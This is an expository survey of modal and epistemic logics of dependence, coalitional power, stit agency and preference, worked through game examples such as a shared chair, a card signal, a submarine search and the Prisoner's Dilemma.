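In both examples, a player learns another's choice by inference. Players can also learn a choice because someone reveals it, and a separate family of logics deals with that. Its basic operator, Kv, means "knows the value of". Ann knows the value of Bob's choice when that choice is the same in every row she considers possible. According to *Beyond knowing that* (2016), the operator goes back to work by Plaza in 1989.

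*Knowing Values and Public Inspection* (van Eijck, Gattinger and Wang, 2016) adds an operator for revealing a value. Suppose an observer knows the table but not which row is current. The formula [c]φ means that φ is true after a *public inspection* of c, which deletes every row where c's value differs from its value in the current row. Reading a thermometer is a public inspection. Describing it as an announcement that the temperature is 27.1°C, or 27.2°C, and so on, would take an infinitely long formula.

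After inspecting Ann's choice, the observer knows Bob's if all the remaining rows agree on it. This is the truth condition of D_Ann Bob, so dependence atoms describe what an inspection would reveal. We can use three laws to remove the inspections from any formula.

- [c]¬φ ↔ ¬[c]φ, because an inspection is always possible and has only one result at a given row.
- [c](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ [c]φ ∧ [c]ψ.
- [c₁]…[cₙ]Kv(d) ↔ D_X d, where X contains c₁, …, cₙ.

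For example, suppose we would not know Bob's choice after learning Ann's, but would know Dan's after also learning Carol's. The formula for this is [Ann](¬Kv(Bob) ∧ [Carol]Kv(Dan)), which the laws turn into ¬D_Ann Bob ∧ D_{Ann, Carol} Dan.

The dependence atoms in the result are necessary. In the table with one chair, the observer knows neither player's choice at LL or at RL, so both rows satisfy the same formulas built from Kv alone. But inspecting Ann's choice reveals Bob's choice at LL and not at RL.

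The same two rows show that the observer may not know what an inspection will reveal. At LL, the formula [Ann]Kv(Bob) is true, but the observer does not know this, because the current row might be RL. Van Eijck and colleagues call this a *de facto* dependence. The observer knows of the dependence if K[Ann]Kv(Bob) is true, which amounts to global dependence among the rows the observer considers possible.

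Inspecting a value that an observer already knows changes nothing if they are the only observer, but it can change something if there are several players. At RL, Ann knows that she is standing, but Bob does not. If her choice is publicly inspected, she learns nothing new about the row, but Bob learns which row she chose, so a statement about his knowledge becomes true.

Announcements are harder to eliminate than inspections. A public announcement of φ deletes the rows where φ is false, and what Ann knew beforehand does not determine whether she then knows Bob's choice. In both of the small games that showed the limits of LFD, Ann has one option and does not know Bob's choice, and the starting rows of the two games satisfy the same formulas. If someone announces that the players are in equilibrium, Ann learns Bob's choice in the game with one equilibrium but not in the game with two. *Beyond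 knowing that* reports a 2013 proof by Wang and Fan that no reduction laws can eliminate announcements unless the language also has a conditional version of Kv.

*Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (Baltag and Smets 2025) extends this conditional operator to groups and adds terms for the value something would have under a condition. Suppose Ann and Bob take different seats out of three, and Ann has seat 1. On the condition that Bob is not in seat 2, Ann can work out that he is in seat 3. The *hypothetical value* of his seat is 3, even if he is actually in seat 2. Groups matter because, when one agent gains access to another's information, the first comes to know whatever the two previously had as distributed knowledge.

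Adding equality to LFD makes it undecidable, but Baltag and Smets prove that their logic, which includes equality, is decidable and has a complete set of axioms. The undecidability proof for LFD relies on Bob's choice being a function of Ann's across the whole table. In Baltag and Smets's models, agents know their own data but may know more, so Ann may be able to distinguish two states in which she makes the same choice. She can therefore know Bob's choice in every state without it being a function of hers.

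### Knowing which function

Players can know that some function connects two things without knowing which function. Suppose Ann sees a card of rank 1 or 2, which Bob cannot see, and then signals high or low. She either signals high only for rank 1 or signals high for both ranks.

| Ann's strategy | Card | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| high only for rank 1 | 1 | high |
| high only for rank 1 | 2 | low |
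| always high | 1 | high |
| always high | 2 | high |

Bob knows that the signal is a function of the card, because Ann follows some strategy and both strategies are functions. When he sees a high signal, he still cannot infer the rank, because a high signal is compatible with both ranks. If he also knows that Ann signals high only for rank 1, he can infer that the card has rank 1.

The table simplifies an example from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025). In that example, a player who knows the other's strategy can infer a hidden card from the other's action. Otherwise, the player must allow for a strategy that prescribes the same action whatever the card is. Ann, the signaller, can rely on the signal only if she knows that Bob knows her strategy.

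LFD can describe the difference if the strategy has its own column. The strategy and the card together determine the signal everywhere, but the card alone does not, since rank 2 occurs with both signals. In the first row, the strategy and the signal together determine the card.

Bob knows that there is a function f such that the signal is f(card), but he doesn't know which function it is. If he did, "there is" would come before "knows": there would be a function f such that Bob knows that the signal is f(card). Ding (2017), in *Epistemic Logic with Functional Dependency Operator*, defines an operator for this stronger claim. Kf(c, d) is true when a single function from a fixed set F gives d's value from c's in every state the agent considers possible.

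If F contains every function, Kf(c, d) is global dependence among the states the agent considers possible, and anyone who knows the table can read the function off it. Ding argues that this is sometimes too weak. Suppose an agent receives the encrypted message 0 and knows nothing about the original text. The message is 0 in every state the agent considers possible, so the constant function 0 maps the text to the message. But the agent has learned nothing about the encryption, and the constant function would probably fail for the next message. If F contains only plausible encryption functions, Kf is correctly false here. The law that anyone who knows d's value also knows a function from c to d therefore depends on F containing every function. Ding gives complete axioms for several choices of F.

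### Common knowledge and pooled knowledge

Players often need to know what others know, as Ann does with her signal. A statement is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The statement must then be true at every state we can reach by a chain of steps, where each step connects two states that some member of the group cannot distinguish.

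With one chair, such a chain connects all three rows, so Ann and Bob have common knowledge only of what is true in every row, for example, that they are not both sitting. The same holds in a full game, where two steps lead from any row to any other. But when Ann and Bob are always in the same city, each in any of its cafés, no chain leads from Paris to Rome. The city is then common knowledge between them, though it varies across the table. So 𝔻_∅, which ranges over the whole table, does not express common knowledge, and LFD has no other modality for it.

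Common and distributed knowledge can also combine. In Shi (2025), *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, Bob and Carter play cards as a team against Alice. Bob and Carter each hold 25 cards of a 52-card deck. They share one more card that both can see, and Alice holds the last card. Alice then looks at the shared card, and Bob and Carter look at hers. Everyone sees who looks at what.

Alice now knows two cards. This is distributed knowledge, which pools what she knew with what Bob and Carter commonly knew. Bob knows his own 25 cards, the shared card and Alice's card, so he can infer that the remaining 25 are Carter's. Carter can infer Bob's hand in the same way, so the whole deal is common knowledge between Bob and Carter. This is *common distributed knowledge*, which is common knowledge between groups that have each pooled their information. Here the groups are Bob with Alice and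 Carter with Alice.

Shi shows that the comparison between the two sides does not depend on the cards. If Alice learns a fact by pooling her information with Bob and Carter's common knowledge, that fact is always common knowledge between Bob and Carter after they have looked at her information. To see why, consider a chain in which each step is between states that both Alice and either Bob or Carter cannot distinguish. Alice cannot distinguish the ends of this chain, and the same chain connects them for Bob and Carter alone. The card game shows that the converse can fail. Shi also gives a complete set of axioms for all such combinations, however deeply nested.

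### Can one relation be both knowledge and choice?

Someone might object that 𝔻_Ann cannot describe both what Ann knows and what her choice guarantees. If she sees Bob's choice, she knows more, but her own choice guarantees no more than before.

One reply is that a relation is only a set of pairs of rows and can represent different things for different players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the usual grid for two players. The cells in one line of the grid all contain the same choice by one player. They are the possibilities that player has to consider and the alternatives among which the other player is free to choose.

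This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Ann's knowledge coincides with her choice only after she decides and before she learns more. Before she decides, she knows only the table, and her knowledge is 𝔻_∅. Once she has decided, it is 𝔻_Ann, and after she sees Bob's choice, it is 𝔻_{Ann, Bob}. Her freedom is 𝔻_Bob throughout, as long as Bob does not react. LFD can therefore distinguish knowledge from choice by changing the subscript, provided that she learns whole choices. If she learns only that Bob is not in seat 2, no set of players corresponds to exactly that information, and her knowledge needs a separate relation.

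A guarantee also does not show that Ann causes anything. At LL, her sitting guarantees that Bob is standing, but whether she sees to it that he stands is a separate question, studied in *stit logics*, which are logics of agency.

*Data-Informed Knowledge and Strategies* (Jiang and Naumov, 2023) separates knowing from choosing. Its models have data variables, which carry information, and actors, who choose actions. The formula S^C_X φ means that anyone who knows the values of the data X knows a joint action by the coalition C that achieves φ, whether or not the members of C know those values.

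In the main example, a submarine has sunk in one square of a three-by-three grid, and its crew has an hour of oxygen left. A robot needs an hour to search one square. The submarine lies on sand in the second row, in a square without an old shipwreck.

| Known data | Squares left | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|
| row | 3 | 3 |
| row, wreck or no wreck | 2 | 2 |
| type of sea floor, wreck or no wreck | 2 | 2 |
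| row, type of sea floor, wreck or no wreck | 1 | 1 |

Even without data, a single robot would save the crew by searching the right square, but nobody knows which square that is. S^C_X φ therefore requires one joint action that works in every state compatible with the data, not just a working action for each state.

Jiang and Naumov prove that their axioms are complete when there are finitely many data variables. The axioms include Armstrong's rules, the S5 laws, and the principle that if X determines Y, then X informs every strategy that Y informs.

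Someone can also learn from data that a strategy exists without learning what it is. Four squares have a sandy floor, two at a depth of 110 metres and two at 115 metres. Someone who knows only that the floor is sandy therefore knows that two robots would be enough for anyone who also knew the depth, but does not know where to send them.

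## What groups can force when choices are not independent

In the submarine example, two robots can save the crew if one joint action works in every square where the submarine may lie. *Coalition logic*, which Marc Pauly introduced in the early 2000s, describes such guarantees but not what the players know. Its formula [C]φ means that the players in C have a joint choice that makes φ true whatever the other players do. Pauly's axioms let separate groups combine their guarantees, which is correct only if the players' choices are independent.

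### Coalition logic

Coalition logic evaluates formulas at *states*. At each state the players face a game, and each profile of choices leads to a next state. A *coalition* is any set of players, including the empty set ∅ and the set N of all players. The formula [C]φ is true at a state when C has a joint choice such that φ is true at every next state to which that choice can lead. (The brackets no longer stand for an inspection, as they did in [Ann]Kv(Bob).)

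In Matching Pennies, neither player can force a win alone, because no single choice wins against both heads and tails, but together they can force a win for either player. Game theorists call the sets of outcomes that a group can force its *α-effectivity*, a notion that Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2015) trace to Moulin and Peleg. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) notes that the formula [C]φ describes what a coalition C can enforce in one step, not what it could achieve eventually.

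Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, list Pauly's axioms. Here ⊤ stands for a tautology and ⊥ for a contradiction.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | [C](φ ∧ ψ) → [C]φ | A coalition that can force two things together can force either of them. |
| Liveness | ¬[C]⊥ | No coalition can force a contradiction. |
| Seriality | [C]⊤ | Every coalition always has some joint choice. |
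| Superadditivity | ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), if C and D share no players | Separate coalitions can join up and force both of their results. |
| Maximality | ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ | All players together can force anything that is not already ruled out. |

With the tautologies, modus ponens and a rule for replacing equivalent formulas, this system is sound and complete.

Superadditivity requires that C and D share no players. In a full game, for example, Ann can force L and can force R, but she can't force both at once. With this requirement, the axiom has two useful consequences.

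- *Larger coalitions can do at least as much.* Suppose C is part of D and can force φ. The remaining members of D can force ⊤, by Seriality, so Superadditivity lets D force φ.
- *Separate coalitions cannot force opposite results.* If C could force φ and D could force ¬φ, together they could force a contradiction, which Liveness forbids.

These two consequences imply that coalitions are independent. Dégremont and Kurzen, in *Cooperation and Stability in Modal Logics*, define coalitions as independent when every set of outcomes that a coalition C can force overlaps with every set that a separate coalition D can force. Suppose two such sets did not overlap. Then D could force the outcome to lie outside C's set, and so could the coalition of everyone outside C, since it includes D. But C can force the outcome to lie inside that set, so C and the coalition of everyone outside C could force opposite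 results.

### Forcing in a table with gaps

We can evaluate [C]φ in a table of admissible profiles if we treat each profile as its own outcome. Chen, Shi and Wang (2023), in *Reasoning about Dependence, Preference and Coalitional Power*, express it in LFD as

𝔼_∅ 𝔻_C φ,

which means that some admissible profile satisfies 𝔻_C φ. The formula 𝔻_C φ alone describes what C's current choices guarantee. With 𝔼_∅ in front, it describes what some choice of theirs would guarantee.

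Under this translation, every axiom of coalition logic except Superadditivity is valid. For example, Maximality holds because no two rows agree on all the players, so if φ is true in some row, the choices that all the players make there guarantee φ.

Ann and Bob's one-chair table, in which Ann sits if she plays L and Bob sits if he plays R, shows how Superadditivity fails.

| Claim | Formula | Truth value | Reason |
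|---|---|---|---|
| Ann can force herself to sit | 𝔼_∅ 𝔻_Ann L(Ann) | true | She sits at LL. |
| Bob can force himself to sit | 𝔼_∅ 𝔻_Bob R(Bob) | true | He sits at RR. |
| Together they can force both to sit | 𝔼_∅ 𝔻_{Ann, Bob} (L(Ann) ∧ R(Bob)) | false | LR is not admissible. |

The two players can even force opposite results. Ann can force Bob to stand, by sitting, and Bob can force himself to sit. Both claims can be true because, in a table with gaps, "can force" means only that some admissible profile contains a choice that guarantees the result. That choice need not be open whatever the other player does. For example, "Ann can force herself to sit" is true even at RR, where she is not free to sit.

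According to Chen, Shi and Wang, superadditivity fails when two admissible profiles, s and t, and two separate coalitions, C and D, are such that no admissible profile agrees with s on C and with t on D. Let φ mean that C chooses as in s, and let ψ mean that D chooses as in t. Then C can force φ and D can force ψ, but no admissible profile satisfies both.

Conversely, suppose a combining profile exists for every such pair, and that C can force φ by choosing as in s and D can force ψ by choosing as in t. The combining profile agrees with s on C and with t on D. Every row that agrees with this profile on both coalitions satisfies φ and ψ, so C and D can force them together. Superadditivity therefore holds for every interpretation of the predicates exactly when one coalition's choice in one row and a separate coalition's choice in another always occur together in some row.

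This condition is the same as having a full model only if we count as a player's options just the choices that player makes in some row. In Chen, Shi and Wang's models, all players share one stock of options, which may include options that nobody ever takes. Suppose two hunters' stock contains stag and hare, but in the only admissible profile both hunt the stag. Three of the four combinations are missing, yet Superadditivity holds, because a coalition can force exactly what is true in the one row. Chen, Shi and Wang give a similar example with four options, in which one player uses only two, the other uses only the other two, and all four resulting combinations occur. The table contains only four of the sixteen possible profiles, but neither player's choice restricts the other's.

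In coalition logic itself, Superadditivity corresponds less closely to independence, because formulas describe the next state and not the choices that led to it. Li and Ju (2024), in *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism*, point out that Superadditivity can be valid in a game structure whose choices are not independent. For instance, if all three profiles in the chair example lead to the same next state, every coalition can force exactly what is true at that state. Superadditivity then holds even though Ann and Bob cannot both sit.

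### Seeing to it that

Coalition logic describes what groups can do, while *stit logic* (from "sees to it that") can also describe what they are doing. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed the theory in *Facing the Future* (2001), and John Horty applied it to obligations in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001).

In stit logic, time is a tree that branches towards the future. A *moment* is a point in the tree, and a *history* is a complete path through it. At each moment, an agent's options *partition* the histories through that moment, so each history lies in exactly one *cell*. By choosing, the agent confines the future to one cell. The following formulas are true or false at a moment and a history through it.

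- [i stit]φ is true when φ is true on every history in the cell that agent i chooses there.
- □φ is true when φ is true on every history through the moment, so that φ is *settled*.
- ◇φ is true when φ is true on at least one history through the moment.

A group's cell is the overlap of its members' cells.

We can read each row of a table as a history. In the chair example, Ann's cells are {LL} and {RL, RR}, and Bob's are {LL, RL} and {RR}. On this reading, [C stit] is 𝔻_C and □ is 𝔻_∅. The one difference is that histories may diverge even when all agents make the same choices, because chance can also affect what happens. A table can represent this with an extra column for chance.

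Stit theory requires *independence of agents*, which means that if we pick any one cell for each agent, some history lies in all of them. The chair example violates this, because Ann's cell {LL} and Bob's cell {RR} have no history in common. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, give Xu's axiom for n agents:

(◇[1 stit]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n stit]φₙ) → ◇([1 stit]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n stit]φₙ).

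If each agent could see to something, there is a history on which they all do so at once.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber also explain how the two logics fit together. Coalition logic's [C]φ amounts to ◇[C stit]Xφ, where X means "at the next moment", so [C] combines three operators. Superadditivity and Xu's axiom express the same requirement. Suppose Ann could see to φ and Bob could see to ψ. By Xu's axiom, there is a history on which both do so. φ and ψ are both true on every history where Ann and Bob make those same choices, so the two of them together could see to both. In the other direction, we apply Superadditivity to the statements "Ann sees to φ" and "Bob sees to ψ". Ann can force the first and Bob the second, so both are true on some history. We cannot carry out this second step in coalition logic, because it has no formula for what an agent is actually doing.

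Independence also rules out seeing to another agent's choice. At LL, Ann's sitting guarantees that Bob stands. The *deliberative stit* operator adds the condition that the result was not settled anyway, and Bob's standing was not settled, because he sits at RR. So by this definition Ann sees to it that Bob stands. In models with independence, Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove the equivalence

[C stit][D stit]φ ↔ [C ∩ D stit]φ.

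When C and D share no agents, the right-hand side becomes □φ, so one agent can see to it that another sees to φ only if φ is settled. This law fails in the chair example, where 𝔻_Ann 𝔻_Bob L(Bob) is true at LL but Bob's standing is not settled. The left-to-right half of the equivalence is the Stepwise axiom, which holds only in full products.

### The cost of independence for groups

In stit logic for individual agents, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete with one agent, as in ordinary propositional logic, and complete for nondeterministic exponential time with two or more. Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that adding group operators makes the problem undecidable for three or more agents, and that no finite set of axioms is complete for the resulting logic.

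With three agents, independence arranges the histories in a three-dimensional grid, and operators for pairs of agents, such as [{Bob, Carol} stit], quantify over the histories along its lines. Logicians already knew that the logic of such grids, called S5³, is undecidable and has no finite set of axioms.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber translate each S5³ formula into group stit, adding the condition that the truth of its atomic statements depends only on what the three agents choose. Otherwise, chance could make these statements true in one history and false in another at the same point of the grid. The translated formula can be true exactly when the original can. The proof that LFD with independence atoms is undecidable uses the same grid, which is needed to encode a tiling.

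Pairs of agents are enough to produce the whole logic of smaller groups. For three agents, the equivalence above turns [Ann stit]φ into

[{Ann, Carol} stit][{Ann, Bob} stit]φ.

The difficulty disappears if we drop independence, because group stit formulas then become LFD formulas over a table with an extra column for chance, and LFD is decidable.

Coalition logic assumes independence but is still decidable, using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, because it can express so little. Each [C] moves straight to the next state, so a formula cannot stay in one game and hold some players' choices fixed while varying the others one after another, which it would have to do to explore the grid.

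Another way to regain decidability is to limit which sets of agents have operators. If the permitted groups form a chain, each contained in the next, Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that the problem is NP-complete. In *Fixing Group STIT*, Khaitovich (2023) obtains decidable logics with finitely many axioms when the collection of groups is small enough. Khaitovich's philosophical reason for the restriction is that not every set of agents is a collective, just as not every combination of individual actions is a collective act.

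### Should a logic of choice assume independence?

The chair is one of several counterexamples. Li and Ju take two others from Marek Sergot. In one, two people want to go through a doorway that is too narrow for both. In the other, one agent can carry a vase indoors from outside and a second can carry it to another place, but they cannot both do so at once. In both cases, each agent has an option that the other's choice can block.

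Defenders of independence can reply that an option another person can block was never an option. To test this, we can keep only the choices that are open whatever the other player does. In LFD, the requirement for Ann's sitting is 𝔻_∅ 𝔼_Bob L(Ann), which is false because she cannot sit when Bob has the chair. Bob's sitting fails the same test. Removing both options leaves only the profile RL, in which both stand. This restores independence, but it implies that neither person can sit on an empty chair.

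A better reply is to redescribe the options as attempts. Both people can try to sit, even if they cannot both succeed.

| Ann | Bob | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tries | doesn't try | Ann sits |
| doesn't try | tries | Bob sits |
| doesn't try | doesn't try | nobody sits |
| tries | tries | Ann sits, or Bob sits, or neither does |

Every combination of choices can now occur, so the choices are independent. Neither player alone can force a seat any more, because the other may try too, so there are no incompatible guarantees to combine under Superadditivity. Together they can still force Ann to sit if she tries and Bob doesn't.

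Li and Ju raise two objections to this move. One is that it makes availability trivial. If everyone can always try anything together, every joint action is available, yet "they cannot sit at the same time" makes sense. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the table still has no result in which both sit. The sentence therefore remains true as a claim about results, though it no longer describes which actions are available.

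Their other objection, that the attempt model gives up *determinism*, is harder to avoid. Determinism is the assumption that each profile has exactly one outcome, but when both people try, nothing in the description settles what happens. We could restore determinism by describing the attempts more finely, for example by how each person lunges for the chair, or by treating nature as a further player who settles the result. Li and Ju find adding nature unnatural in some cases. If two people throw a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems strange to suppose that nature contributed.

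Independence is also not needed to ensure that the players always have some way of acting together. Even without it, each available choice of a coalition combines with *at least one* available choice of the others, whereas independence requires it to combine with *all* of them.

Assuming that players choose independently is harmless in games like rock-paper-scissors or the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no player's move interferes with another's. When actions do interfere, we have to either let one player's choice block another's options or accept that the results of actions are uncertain.

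### Coalition logics without independence

Li and Ju's *minimal coalition logic* drops independence, Seriality and determinism. Its models assign a set of possible next states to each profile at each state. A profile is available when this set is not empty, and a coalition's joint choice is available when it is part of an available profile.

One of their examples violates all three assumptions. Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory with only one gas mask and a damaged container of toxic gas that may leak.

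| Adam | Bob | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | both survive, or both die |
| wears the mask | nothing | Adam survives, and Bob may or may not |
| nothing | wears the mask | Bob survives, and Adam may or may not |

Independence fails because no row has both men wearing the mask, and determinism fails because no row has a unique result. Seriality fails in states where one man has died, because Li and Ju assume that neither man then has an available action. Adam and Bob can each force their own survival, but together they cannot force the survival of both, as they could with two masks.

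The minimal logic keeps Liveness and modus ponens and adds two axioms and a rule.

- *Monotonicity of goals*: [∅](φ → ψ) → ([C]φ → [C]ψ). If φ implies ψ at every next state, a coalition that can force φ can force ψ.
- *Monotonicity of coalitions*: [C]φ → [D]φ, if C is part of D.
- *Conditional necessitation*: from a theorem φ, infer [C]ψ → [∅]φ. A law of the logic is true at every next state, provided that there is one.

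In Pauly's system, Superadditivity and Seriality imply that a coalition D can force whatever any smaller coalition C within it can force. Here this principle needs its own axiom. It still holds, because any available choice of C is part of an available profile, and that profile contains a choice for the rest of D.

Adding Seriality, Superadditivity and the following axiom gives back full coalition logic:

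[C](φ ∨ ψ) → ([C]φ ∨ [N]ψ).

Under the axiom for determinism, if a group C can force "φ or ψ", then either C can force φ or all the players together can force ψ. Suppose C has a choice that guarantees "φ or ψ" but not φ. Then some profile containing that choice leads to a state where φ is false and ψ is true. If that profile has only one outcome, all the players together can force ψ by choosing it.

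Since we can add or omit each of the three axioms separately, there are eight logics. In their second paper, Li and Ju prove that all eight are complete. Their proof combines premises of the form [C]φ when a single joint choice can achieve all their goals. With independence, we can combine any premises whose coalitions have no members in common. Without it, we can use at most one premise about a non-empty coalition, together with premises about the empty coalition. Suppose that [Ann]p, [Bob]q and [∅]r are true. With independence we can infer [{Ann, Bob}](p ∧ q ∧ r), and without it only [Ann](p ∧ r) and [Bob](q ∧ r).

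Others had dropped some of these assumptions earlier. According to *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025), Royakkers and Hughes used models without independence or determinism in a logic of programs, and Jiang and Naumov used non-deterministic models in coalition logic.

### Powers without a list of actions

One can also start from coalitions' powers, without mentioning the actions behind them, and ask which collections of powers can come from some game. Pauly answered this question for ordinary coalition logic, and Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini later corrected the result. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes study it for games without independence and distinguish two kinds of power. An *alpha power* is a set of outcomes to which a coalition can confine the result. An *actual power* is the exact set of outcomes that one of the coalition's choices leaves open.

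In one example, two robots, a and b, control a warehouse gate, and a has higher authority. Robot a can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to b, who can then open or close it. The example compares a gate where delegation works with one where delegating always closes the gate.

| Robot a's choice | Outcomes left open if delegation works | Outcomes left open if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
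| open | open | open |
| close | closed | closed |
| delegate | open, closed | closed |

Every coalition has the same alpha powers at both gates. For example, a can force the gate open and can force it closed. But a has the actual power that leaves both outcomes possible only at the gate where delegation works. The same formulas of coalition logic hold at both gates, since [C]φ depends only on what C can force. The difference in actual powers matters for describing a coalition that reaches its own goal while leaving others able to reach theirs. *Socially Friendly Coalition Logic* has an operator for this.

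In a table, the actual powers of a group C are C's cells. Because of the missing profile, Ann's power {LL} and Bob's power {RR} do not overlap.

With three or more players, comparing a coalition's powers only with those of the coalitions inside it is no longer enough to characterize actual powers. The powers of {a, b} and {b, c}, for example, must also come from the same collection of profiles. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes solve this problem for any finite number of players in the four classes of games that do not assume independence, and they extend the solution to alpha powers. The problem is harder under independence, the usual assumption in game theory, because the natural condition they add for it, that compatible powers can combine, is not sufficient for actual powers.

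### Between the minimal logic and Pauly's

Other logics besides the eight lie between minimal coalition logic and Pauly's. Wang and Dou (2026), in *The Lattice of Coalition Logics Between MCL and CL*, study every logic in this range for a fixed set of at least two players. They begin with a small game in which two players, a and b, can only make matching choices.

| Player a | Player b | Next state | What is true there | Moves available there |
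|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | u | p | none |
| 1 | 1 | v | q | one, leading back to v |

Player a can force p by choosing 0, and b can force q by choosing 1. They cannot force both p and q together, because the profile in which a chooses 0 and b chooses 1 is not available, so superadditivity fails. Seriality fails one step later, because the game ends at u.

The formula "either this instance of Superadditivity is true, or every next state has an available move" is a theorem of two of the logics. Its second half is always true in the logic that adds only Seriality, and its first half is always true in the logic that adds only Superadditivity. But the formula is false in this game, so it is not a theorem of the minimal logic. The theorems that the two logics share therefore form another logic, which is stronger than the minimal one and is not one of the eight.

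This shared logic is hard to axiomatize. The failures of Superadditivity and Seriality are one step apart here, but any number of ordinary moves can separate them, so the axioms must describe arbitrarily long sequences of moves. Wang and Dou prove that no set of axioms, even an infinite one, is enough if its formulas nest the coalition operators only up to a fixed depth. The same holds for the theorems shared by any two of the eight logics, unless one contains the other.

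A logic is just below Pauly's if it is weaker but adding any of his theorems that it lacks gives back his whole system. Only one such logic lacks Seriality. Among those that keep it, infinitely many lack independence, infinitely many lack determinism, and infinitely many lack both. So there is no single smallest way to give up independence.

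## Nash equilibrium, Pareto optimality and the core in a logic of dependence

LFD and coalition logic describe what players' choices guarantee, but neither has formulas for the players' preferences. Chen and colleagues add preferences to LFD to get LPFD, the *logic of preference and functional dependence*, which can express, among other things, that a profile is a Nash equilibrium.

### One operator with three indices

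A model of LPFD consists of a table of admissible profiles and, for each player, an ordering that specifies when one row is at least as good as another for that player. The ordering is reflexive and transitive, but a player may be unable to compare some rows. Row t is *strictly better* than row s for a player when t is at least as good as s and s is not at least as good as t.

The operator ⟦X, Y, Z⟧ replaces 𝔻_X. The formula ⟦X, Y, Z⟧φ is true at a row s when φ is true at every admissible row that

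- agrees with s on X,
- is at least as good as s for every player in Y, and
- is strictly better than s for every player in Z.

The formula ⟪X, Y, Z⟫φ means that φ is true at some such row. If Y and Z are empty, ⟦X, Y, Z⟧φ is just 𝔻_X φ.

Since ⊥ is true nowhere, ⟦X, Y, Z⟧⊥ is true exactly when no such row exists. This is useful because many concepts in game theory require that no improvement of a certain kind is possible. Nash equilibrium rules out improvements that one player can make alone. Weak Pareto optimality requires that no alternative is strictly better for every member of a group, and strong Pareto optimality requires that no alternative is strictly better for one member and at least as good for the rest.

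Let −X be the set of players outside X, and let ⋀_{x∈X} join one formula for each member of X with "and". Then the three concepts are:

| Concept | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, Na(X) | ⋀_{x∈X} ⟦−{x}, ∅, {x}⟧⊥ |
| Weak Pareto optimality, wPa(X) | ⟦−X, ∅, X⟧⊥ |
| Strong Pareto optimality, sPa(X) | ⋀_{x∈X} ⟦−X, X, {x}⟧⊥ |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Whatever the other does, defecting earns a player more, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With the pay-offs that Chen and colleagues use, the formulas for the group of Ann and Bob have these truth values:

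| Ann | Bob | Pay-offs | Na | wPa | sPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 9, 9 | false | true | true |
| C | D | 0, 10 | false | true | true |
| D | C | 10, 0 | false | true | true |
| D | D | 1, 1 | true | false | false |

At CC, Na is false because Ann could move to DC and earn 10. At CD she could move to DD and earn 1 instead of 0, and at DC Bob could do the same. At DD, either player would drop to 0 by switching alone, so Na is true. But CC is better for both players, so neither version of Pareto optimality holds at DD. The other three rows, including the two very unequal ones, are Pareto optimal because moving from any of them to another row makes somebody worse off.

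So Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality hold at opposite rows of this table, yet the formula for one is a special case of the formula for the other. If X contains only x, then wPa({x}) is ⟦−{x}, ∅, {x}⟧⊥, which is exactly x's part of Na(X). The formula sPa({x}) is ⟦−{x}, {x}, {x}⟧⊥. It adds only that the alternative is at least as good for x, which is already true of any strictly better alternative. Therefore

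Na(X) ↔ ⋀_{x∈X} wPa({x}) ↔ ⋀_{x∈X} sPa({x}).

A profile is a Nash equilibrium when it is Pareto optimal for each player alone, with everyone else's choice held fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection (DD) is optimal for Ann alone and for Bob alone but not for the pair.

The formulas also apply to part of a group. In another example by Chen and colleagues, three students each decide whether to go out. If the third student stays home, the pay-offs to the other two, a and b, are as follows.

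| a | b | Pay-offs to a and b | Na({a, b}) | wPa({a, b}) | sPa({a, b}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| out | out | 1, 1 | false | false | false |
| out | home | 1, 2 | false | true | false |
| home | out | 2, 1 | false | true | false |
| home | home | 2, 2 | true | true | true |

The two middle rows satisfy the weak version but not the strong one. When a goes out and b stays home, no alternative is better for both, because b already has the highest pay-off in the table. But if a also stayed home, a would gain and b would lose nothing. The last row is optimal for a and b given that the third student stays home, but not for all three students, who would each earn 4 if they all went out.

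### Equilibria that come from gaps

In a table with missing profiles, a profile may be a Nash equilibrium because a player has no alternative available. Suppose that Ann and Bob have one chair between them and each cares only about sitting down. At LL, Ann has the chair. Bob would rather sit, but no admissible row differs from LL only in his choice, so LL is a Nash equilibrium. RR is one for the same reason. RL is not an equilibrium, because either of them could sit down.

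This is a general law that connects dependence with equilibrium:

D_{−{x}} x → Na({x}).

If the others' choices fix x's choice, the current row is the only admissible one where the others all choose as they do now, and no row is strictly better than itself. If only matching choices were admissible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, CC would therefore be an equilibrium. So in LPFD, Na is true both when nobody wants to switch alone and when nobody can. In an ordinary game, players with at least two options can always switch, so an outcome is an equilibrium only when nobody wants to switch alone.

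### Other things being equal

The first index of the operator works like the clause "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008) had already built a modal logic around this clause in *Everything Else Being Equal*, based on Georg Henrik von Wright's work on preference in the 1960s. In one of their examples, a person prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, whether or not they have boots, but may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them. These preferences are consistent because the first applies only when the person has boots in both situations or in neither.

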